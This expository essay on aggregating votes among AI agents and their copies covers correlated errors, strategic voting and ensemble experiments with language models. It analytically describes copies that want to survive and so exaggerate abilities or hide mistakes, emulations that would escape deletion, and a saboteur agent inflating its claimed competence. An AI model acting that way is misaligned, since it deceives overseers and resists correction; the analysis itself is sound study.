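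Ten copies of an agent may have interests that count ten times, even if those interests are identical, but their identical opinions about a factual matter such as concrete count only once as evidence. Giving each lineage of copies one vote can therefore badly misjudge how much is at stake for them, though it comes much closer to weighing their evidence correctly.

Copies that gather independent evidence count separately. Suppose each drills its own sample, and their errors are independent. Each then has a weight of 0.41, and the group should overrule the specialist if at least eight of the ten copies disagree with it. This rule is right with probability 0.906, compared with 0.814 if all eleven agents have one vote each. The copies' separate work makes equal voting much more accurate, but it is still less accurate than leaving the decision to the specialist.

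Even with different samples, the copies may not be fully independent. Voters who never communicate can still have *common causes* behind their votes, such as a misleading report or a method they all learned. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) analyzes a jury whose members vote on the basis of one shared body of evidence. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, which is usually below 1.

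Copies of a program share its methods, so their errors have a common cause. Suppose those methods suit three quarters of questions, on which each copy has a competence of 0.7, and are misleading on the rest, where its competence is 0.3. The average is 0.6, as before. A majority of three copies with separate samples is right with probability 0.75 × 0.784 + 0.25 × 0.216 = 0.642. Adding more copies raises this probability towards 0.75 but never above it, because a very large group is almost always wrong on the misleading questions.

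The majority opinion of a million such copies should therefore have the weight of one voter with a competence of 0.75. That weight is log 3, half the specialist's log 9. Two different programs with equally unreliable but unrelated methods, each running in a million copies, would together have the same weight as the specialist.

### How many votes a correlated group is worth

The *error correlation*, r, is the degree to which voters tend to be wrong on the same questions. At 0 they err independently, and at 1 they always err together. It determines how much the average vote varies by chance. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and call the variance of one vote v. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the average of n votes has variance

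(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of m independent votes has variance v/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This m is the *effective number of votes*. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives the same formula for the number of independent experts equivalent to a correlated panel.

| Error correlation | 10 votes are worth | 100 votes are worth | Upper limit for any number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
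| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.3, adding ninety votes to the first ten improves the group's accuracy only slightly. Measuring how strongly the errors of actual AI models correlate requires experiments.

The effective number describes the variance of the average vote, so it doesn't fully determine how often the majority is right. In the example with a competence of 0.7 or 0.3, r is 0.125, the upper limit is eight votes, and the majority is right at most 75% of the time, however many copies vote. Suppose instead that the copies have a competence of 0.93 on about 21% of questions and 0.51 on the others. Their average competence is still about 0.6 and r is still about 0.125, but the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right, because competence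 is above one half on every question. To predict whether more copies will help, a group therefore needs to know whether there are questions on which most of them are wrong.

Errors can also correlate negatively, and then the best rule may not be a weighted vote. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If the other two are each independently right with probability 0.9, the majority is right with probability 0.81. When all three agree, they are all wrong, because one of them always is. A rule that follows a two-to-one majority but reverses a unanimous vote is therefore right with probability 0.82.

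### Voting against one's own evidence

An agent that shares a goal with the other voters may have a good reason to vote against its own evidence. Suppose three agents, each with a competence of 0.7, will patch the concrete only if all three vote to do so, and one agent's test suggests replacing it. That agent's vote matters only if both of the others vote to patch, because otherwise the group will replace the concrete anyway. In that case two tests favour patching and one favours replacement, so patching is probably better, and the agent should vote for it.

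If all three agents follow their own evidence, the group is right with probability 0.658. If one of them always votes to patch, this rises to 0.7. But if all three reason the same way and always vote to patch, it falls to 0.5. Copies of one program are especially likely to make this mistake, since they will probably all reach the same conclusion about how to vote.

*Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) shows that even when all voters want the same result, sincere voting may not be a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Condorcet's theorem assumes sincere votes, so it needs a further argument if voters reason strategically.

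The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a jury of nine that decides by simple majority. A juror who believes the defendant is guilty notes that her vote matters only if the other eight are split four to four. She reasons that four competent colleagues must then believe the defendant is innocent, so she votes to acquit. Her conclusion doesn't follow if jurors recognise guilt and innocence equally well, because the other eight votes then cancel out and her own evidence should determine her vote.

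Her reasoning can be sound if jurors are better at recognising guilt than innocence. Suppose they vote "guilty" 90% of the time when the defendant is guilty, and "innocent" 60% of the time when he is innocent. An "innocent" vote is then six times as likely if he is innocent as if he is guilty, while a "guilty" vote is only 2.25 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, a four-to-four split makes innocence about 50 times as likely as guilt. Even after she adds her own evidence of guilt, innocence is about 22 times as likely.

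McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, offers a more hopeful result, which relies on the shared goal. The combination of voting strategies that gives the group its best chance of being right must be an equilibrium, because if one voter could improve that chance by changing only her own strategy, the combination would not be the best. Strategic voters therefore have an equilibrium in which they do at least as well as sincere voters would.

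Agents can therefore sometimes achieve the effect of unequal weights while casting equal votes. In the group with one specialist and two generalists, one generalist could always vote to patch and the other always to replace. Their votes would cancel, the specialist would decide, and the group would be right with probability 0.9 instead of 0.792. Ten copies could do the same by splitting five to five, though they would need a way to assign sides, such as by serial number.

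The agents can also end up in a bad equilibrium. If everyone always votes to patch, no single agent can change the result by voting differently, so none has a reason to stop. A group can avoid this by agreeing on its strategies before the vote, which is much easier when nobody can gain by breaking the agreement.

### Exchanging evidence instead of voting

Agents that can agree on a strategy might do better to share what they know than just to vote, because a ballot doesn't show how strong a voter's evidence is. Suppose each of three agents is equally likely to have clear evidence, on which it is right 90% of the time, or useless evidence, on which it is right half the time. Each agent is right 70% of the time on average, so a simple majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the agents also report which kind of evidence they have, the group can ignore votes based on useless evidence and be right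 85.9% of the time.

Agents can learn more by sharing everything they know than by reporting only how confident they are. One agent may know which supplier delivered the concrete, and another may know that this supplier's concrete fails early. Neither fact is alarming on its own, so all the agents might vote to patch with great confidence, even though those two together could have shown that the concrete will crumble.

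The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same probabilities and reason by Bayes' rule cannot "agree to disagree". If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) So two such agents with a shared goal should be suspicious if they have openly stated their probabilities and still disagree.

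Agents that share one goal can agree on a probability without pooling their evidence. Suppose a pump is safe exactly when two switches are in the same position. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, and each of two agents sees a different switch. Both agents put the probability that the pump is safe at 50%, and neither changes its estimate on hearing the other's. They could find out whether the pump is safe by telling each other the positions of their switches.

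Once agents have exchanged all their evidence, voting is useful only if they interpret the evidence differently. Exact copies that reason in the same way would reach the same conclusion, so one could decide for the rest. Agents with different programs might still disagree about what the evidence means, and a vote could combine their interpretations.

Communication has costs, however. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed *team theory* to study groups whose members share one goal but have different information. It compares the benefit of better decisions with the cost of the messages they require. If the right repair is worth 10 units more than the wrong one, reporting the quality of evidence in the earlier example is worth 10 × (0.859 − 0.784) = 0.75 units. The agents should send these reports only if their total cost is less than that. If ten thousand agents have each read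 a million pages, they may only have time to share their votes.

Trust is a further limit, because an agent that appears to share the goal may be faulty, or an outsider may have tampered with it. Suppose one of eleven agents is a saboteur that always supports the worse alternative, and the other ten each have a competence of 0.7. With equal votes, the group is right if at least six of the ten are right, which happens with probability 0.85. This is only modestly worse than the 0.92 it would achieve without a saboteur. But if the group bases each agent's weight on its claimed competence, the saboteur can claim 0.999. Its weight of 6.9 then outweighs the others unless all ten oppose it, and the group is right less than 3% of the time.

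Equal votes limit the harm that any one untrustworthy agent can do, which is a reason to keep them even when some agents are more competent than others. This protection fails if an attacker tampers with a program before someone copies it, because every copy is then compromised and has its own vote. Limiting a program and all its copies to one vote between them would restore the protection.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines two nations that don't trust each other and whose governments consist of copies of emulated human minds. Teams with copies from both sides could enforce a treaty between the nations. To prevent members from passing secret codes, the teams would use only short public messages, though each member could alert the outside world independently. They couldn't share all their evidence this way, but they could still vote or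 raise an alarm.

### Copies that each want to survive

Agents can have identical programs without sharing a goal. Suppose two exact copies each want to be the one that keeps running, and there is room for only one. Both goals can be written as "keep me running", but the copies rank the outcomes in opposite ways. Even after sharing all their evidence, they would each vote for themselves and tie. Harsanyi's weights matter again here, because giving more weight to one copy's utility makes its survival the better outcome. If both copies only wanted at least one of them to survive, they would have no conflict and could toss a coin to decide which one keeps running.

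The arguments about competence also depend on whether each copy wants to survive. Suppose the homeowners will keep only the copy that is best at judging concrete. Copies that care only about the repair would report their abilities honestly. If each wants to survive, all of them have a reason to exaggerate. Their advice on the repair also becomes less reliable, because a copy that admits a mistake might not be kept.

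Shulman calls a group of related emulations a *superorganism* if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for aims they share. He argues that this readiness would bring large economic benefits. An operator could save an emulation in its most alert and productive state, make a copy whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterward. Members of a superorganism would accept this, whereas emulations that cared about their own survival would rather escape. Shulman expects superorganisms to outbid such emulations for computers in a competitive market.

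Emulated humans might accept deletion for several reasons. Some people think survival consists in psychological continuity, and that losing a copy made last night is therefore no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He acknowledges that the survey asked about a person's successor, not about other copies of the same original. Someone may also value a cause more than her own life, as a soldier does. Even an emulation that cares only about its own successors has a reason to make them care about one another. An emulation that values two future copies equally will do best by its own standard if each copy values the other as much as itself.

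A superorganism's votes can still conflict with the utilitarian standard. Shulman imagines a power that could destroy its rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Individuals who cared about themselves would each face a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism that could quickly replace its lost members, those losses would be no worse than its everyday deletions. Its members might approve the attack unanimously, but their vote would be evidence only that the attack served their shared aims. It would not account for the rival's losses. If welfare consists of good and bad experiences, it could also fail to account for what the dead members lost, however willing they were to die.

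Shared goals may not last, because copies that have different experiences can come to value different things. Shulman suggests that members of a superorganism could consent to deletion after a limited time, so that fresh copies of the same saved state could replace them before their values drifted apart. This would keep their goals the same, but it would also prevent them from developing the different ways of thinking that make extra votes informative. Members could leave written evidence for their replacements, but a habit of judgement acquired over years of separate work would be much harder to pass on, and copies that lived long enough to acquire one might no longer want the same things.

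## What experiments with voting machines show

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters are equally competent and err independently. Researchers have tested both assumptions on artificial agents with a common task, first on small robots and since 2022 mostly on language models. Each experiment scores the group against known answers. The scores don't reflect any interests the agents may have, so the results concern votes as evidence of the correct answer and cannot show how much weight anyone's welfare deserves.

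The voters duplicate one another more in some experiments than in others. Some researchers take repeated answers from a single model. Others give copies of a model different instructions, or combine models from different companies.

### Robots that advertise the better site for longer

*How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?* (2019), a survey of swarm robotics, lists a study by Gabriele Valentini and colleagues in which 100 Kilobots, robots about the size of a coin, chose between two sites. Each robot inspected a site and broadcast its preference to its neighbours, broadcasting for longer if the site was better. It then adopted the preference of the majority around it.

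Every message counted equally, but robots that favoured the better site sent more. Suppose half the robots favour each site and supporters of the better one broadcast for twice as long. Two thirds of the messages are then for the better site, and a robot that follows the majority of three random messages adopts it with probability 20/27, or about 74%. Nobody has to know which robots are competent, because a site's quality determines how much influence its supporters have.

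A robot could instead copy one random neighbour, a method called the voter model. *Evolution of Collective Decision-Making Mechanisms for Collective Perception* (2023) describes the voter model as accurate but slow on average, and majority rule as fast but less accurate. Majority rule amplifies any lead, including an accidental one for the worse site.

### Forty answers from one model

Language models can choose each piece of text at random from the likelier options, so a model may answer the same question differently each time. For *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), researchers drew 40 answers from a model, each with its own written reasoning, and took the most common final answer. On arithmetic, this was more accurate than a single answer for all four models they tested. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), using 40 samples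 raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and further samples added little.

When there are many possible answers, voting can work even if the model is usually wrong. If 30% of its samples give the right number and the rest are spread evenly over 14 wrong ones, each wrong number gets only 5% of the votes. But if one wrong number gets 40%, extra samples make it more likely to win.

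*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as samples accumulate, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Take a model with these invented success rates:

| Share of questions | Samples that are right | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 80% | right |
| One quarter | 40% | right |
| One quarter | 20% | wrong |

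One sample is right 55% of the time, and a very large vote 75% of the time. The earlier copies whose methods misled them on a quarter of questions had the same ceiling. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, a similar shortfall remains even if the group weights each vote by an accurate score for the answer.

### Voting against discussion

Copies of a model might correct some of their mistakes if they could read one another's answers before voting. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this with five copies of one small model on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. In some runs the copies only voted. In others they first debated for two, three or five rounds, and each copy read all the others' answers, read only some of them, or worked through a central agent. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

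| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72% | 62% |
| Majority vote without debate | 77% | 72% |
| Best form of debate | 74% | 70% |
| Worst form of debate | 66% | 57% |

The gap between voting and debate was widest in arithmetic. A single copy of Qwen was right 81% of the time, and the majority of five copies was right 99% of the time. After three rounds of debate among the five, the majority was right only 67% of the time. But some forms of debate beat voting by about two points on medicine and nearly three on common sense. With a larger Qwen model, the best debates and the plain vote scored almost the same on the two benchmarks the researchers tried.

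Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each copy keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds one to that tally whenever another copy gives that answer. Suppose a copy's tally is 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads the answer of an identical copy. With probability 0.6 that answer is right, and the first copy's chance of being right rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 it is wrong, and the chance falls to 3/6. The first copy's average chance of being right is therefore 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before.

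Copies in this model count answers without judging the reasons for them, so the model excludes the main benefit people hope for from debate. When the researchers prevented copies from abandoning right answers, average accuracy rose as high as 84%. Discussion could therefore help agents that are good at recognising a sound argument. These copies also had no private facts to share, because all five had read the same question. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about agents like the two that each know half of the story about the concrete supplier.

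### Copies with different instructions

Researchers have tried to make copies less alike by giving them different roles. In another of Choi and colleagues' experiments, the five copies of Qwen answered GSM8K as an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. The majority was right 93.7% of the time, about the same as the 94.0% for copies without roles, although the copies with roles were individually less accurate. On the medical questions, roles raised the majority's accuracy from 79.4% to 82.4%, and debate then raised it to as much as 84.2%.

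*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested a similar idea in competition mathematics by giving different copies of a model different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. The paper reports that this did not solve the problem of correlated errors, and that the choice of model mattered much more.

A role or a strategy changes how a copy approaches a question but gives it no new facts. These results therefore don't show how much copies would gain from separate evidence, for example if each drilled its own sample of the concrete.

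### Different models that make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies may not solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In a collection covering 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. In a collection covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

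Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options that could also mislead people, but that would not make the votes any more independent. Kim and colleagues also find more agreement between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. A group that gives each company's model its own vote could therefore count near-duplicates as separate votes without realising it.

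Error correlation differs from agreement on wrong answers because it also depends on how often two models are wrong on the same question. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured a correlation of 0.80 between samples from one strong model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Combining three votes from different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three votes from one model.

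*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, and those in the same family share a design and training method. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. The last column below applies the earlier formula for the effective number of votes. The upper limit of that number is 1 divided by the correlation.

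| Voters | Error correlation | Most that any number of votes is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from one model (Chen) | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| Image models from the same family (Bugaud) | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Different small models, numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Image models from different families (Bugaud) | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Different models of similar accuracy (Chen) | 0.42 | 2.4 |

The tasks differ, so the ranking is only approximate. Belonging to the same family also matters less on some tasks, and it added no clear correlation on the numerical estimates. But every value is well above zero, so treating even different models as independent voters would greatly overstate the evidence.

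Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested whether allowing for correlation between models' errors improves predictions. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on yes-or-no tasks, estimated each model's errors from half of the cases, and predicted how badly committees would do on the rest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, predictions that assumed independent errors scored 0.840, and those that allowed for correlation scored 0.967.

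Li and Hai also show that correlation can change the best threshold. Suppose a committee of three models screens applications, and each model is wrong 20% of the time. On bad applications they always err together, so 20% of these get through no matter how many approvals the committee requires. On good applications they err independently. Requiring three approvals would let through 51% of the good applications, requiring two would let through 90%, and requiring one would let through 99%. The committee should therefore accept an application if at least one model approves it.

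### The limits of measuring correlation in pairs

Groups of models with the same competence and error correlation can differ in how accurate their majority votes are, even if that correlation is zero. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two right. In one group, all three are wrong on the first question and exactly one is wrong on each of the others. In another group, all three are right on the first question and exactly one is right on each of the others. The correlation between any two models' errors is zero in both groups, yet a majority vote gets three questions right in the first group and only one in the second.

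Chen points out that a router, a vote or any other rule that selects one of the models' answers must fail when all the answers are wrong. He gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, about twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2% is uncertain because it is based on only 17 such problems.

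Multiple-choice tests may hide these shared failures, because some model is likely to guess correctly. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options, there were 10 questions that no model answered correctly. A panel of five language models graded the free answers, which adds some uncertainty, but this format is closer to real decisions, which rarely come with a list of options that is sure to include the right one.

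### When extra votes do harm

When members differ in competence, an equal vote can be less accurate than the group's best member even if their errors are uncorrelated, as in the example of the specialist and two generalists. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models that ranged from cheap to highly capable. An equal vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group on a hard set of questions, and 2 points less accurate on easier questions.

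*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the test questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper concludes that no rule for combining answers could recover the right ones without an answer key. That conclusion seems too strong, since it rests on a comparison with a plain majority, and a weighted vote might have done better.

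Adding voters can also lower accuracy when votes are weighted. Bugaud used log-odds weights, which depend on each model's competence but ignore correlation. When he went from 4 models to 17 by adding more members of the same families, accuracy on general questions about images fell from 87.2% to 86.7%. With the right weights, the extra votes could not have lowered accuracy, since they could have been given zero weight.

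### Weighted against equal votes

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) compared voting rules for nine small models on 1,560 questions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) combined four stronger models, each from a different family. The four models chose the better of two responses, answered general-knowledge questions, and predicted which new and expectant mothers would drop out of a telephone health programme.

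| Voters and task | Equal votes | Log-odds weights | Best single model | Basis of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, mixed questions (Rozza and colleagues) | 63.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | Answer key for half the questions |
| Four models, better response (Ai and colleagues) | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% | Agreement between models |
| Four models, general knowledge (Ai and colleagues) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% | Agreement between models |
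| Four models, health programme (Ai and colleagues) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% | Agreement between models |
| 17 models, general image questions (Bugaud) | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% | Answer key for the test itself |
| 17 models, text in images (Bugaud) | 85.7% | 85.9% | 82.9% | Answer key for the test itself |
| 17 models, reasoning about images (Bugaud) | 63.7% | 64.0% | 64.3% | Answer key for the test itself |

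Weighted votes beat equal votes in all seven rows, but they beat the best single model in only four. Bugaud also calculated his weights from the same questions he tested them on, which gives them an unfair advantage.

The gains range from 0.2 to 10 percentage points. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) partly explains this range. For independent judges that are each slightly better than chance, the advantage of log-odds weights grows with the variance of the judges' accuracy. Equal votes therefore lose little accuracy when the models have similar ability, like the strong models in Ai and colleagues' test, and much more when a few good models are mixed with many weak ones.

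Rozza and colleagues gained nearly as much accuracy by changing the ballot. They sampled each model eight times and divided its vote among its answers in proportion to how often it gave each one. A model that gave the same answer eight times had more effect than one that split four to four. With equal weights, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 71.4%. Adding competence weights raised it to about 76%, slightly above the best single model. Most of the gain over that model came from mathematics problems, where it was unusually weak and another model was strong.

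### One vote per family

Bugaud also tested a rule close to one vote per lineage. Each family first chose an answer by a weighted vote among its own members, then cast one ballot, weighted by the family's accuracy. Accuracy was 0.1 points lower than with ordinary log-odds weights on general image questions, 0.6 points lower on questions about text in images, and 0.2 points higher on reasoning about images.

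Family voting helped when related models had outvoted a better one. On the 2.5% of general image questions where the best model was right but the majority was wrong, it raised accuracy from 0% to 26%. On the 48% where both had been right, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points because it gave weak families too much influence. Since the second group was much larger, the loss slightly outweighed the gain.

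A milder discount worked better. It divides each model's weight by its family's size to the power 0.4, so five equally competent models from one family have the combined weight of about 2.6 unrelated models. This beat ordinary log-odds weights on all three tasks, but only by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Related models with an error correlation of 0.67 still add some information, so treating them as exact copies discounts their votes too heavily.

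### Learning whom to trust without an answer key

A group that already knew the right answers would not need to vote, so it has to estimate its members' competence indirectly. It can test them on past questions or look at how often they agree.

To see how agreement reveals competence, suppose there are two alternatives and voters err independently. Voters with competences p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

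a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which gives 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Take the specialist with a competence of 0.9 and the two generalists with 0.6. The specialist agrees with each generalist 58% of the time, and the generalists agree with each other 52% of the time. The values of 2a − 1 are then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. For the specialist,

(2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64,

so p is 0.9, assuming that the voters do better than chance. The group has identified its specialist without knowing a single right answer.

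In one of their methods, Ai and colleagues choose the competences that best reproduce the agreement rates between all the models. Rozza and colleagues start from estimates of each model's competence, use them to calculate how likely each answer is to be right, then update the competences to fit those probabilities. They repeat these steps until the estimates stabilize. With one answer per model, voting with the resulting weights gave the right answer 72.3% of the time, close to the 73.0% achieved with weights set using an answer key.

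Both methods assume that errors are independent, but Rozza and colleagues' models agreed on wrong answers more often than independence predicts. Weighting the votes still produced good choices, but the method gave the chosen answers an average probability of 99% when only 77% were right. A group that used such a figure to decide whether to check the concrete again would hardly ever check it.

The failure would be much worse if the two generalists were exact copies that always voted the same way. Their agreement rate would be 100%, so the same calculation would give each copy a competence of 1 and the specialist a competence of 0.58. The copies would decide everything, and the group would be right 60% of the time instead of 90%. Treating the copies as one voter removes this error but leaves only two voters, and a single agreement rate can't determine two competences. The homeowners would then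 need a third agent that errs independently of the others, or past repairs whose outcome they already know.
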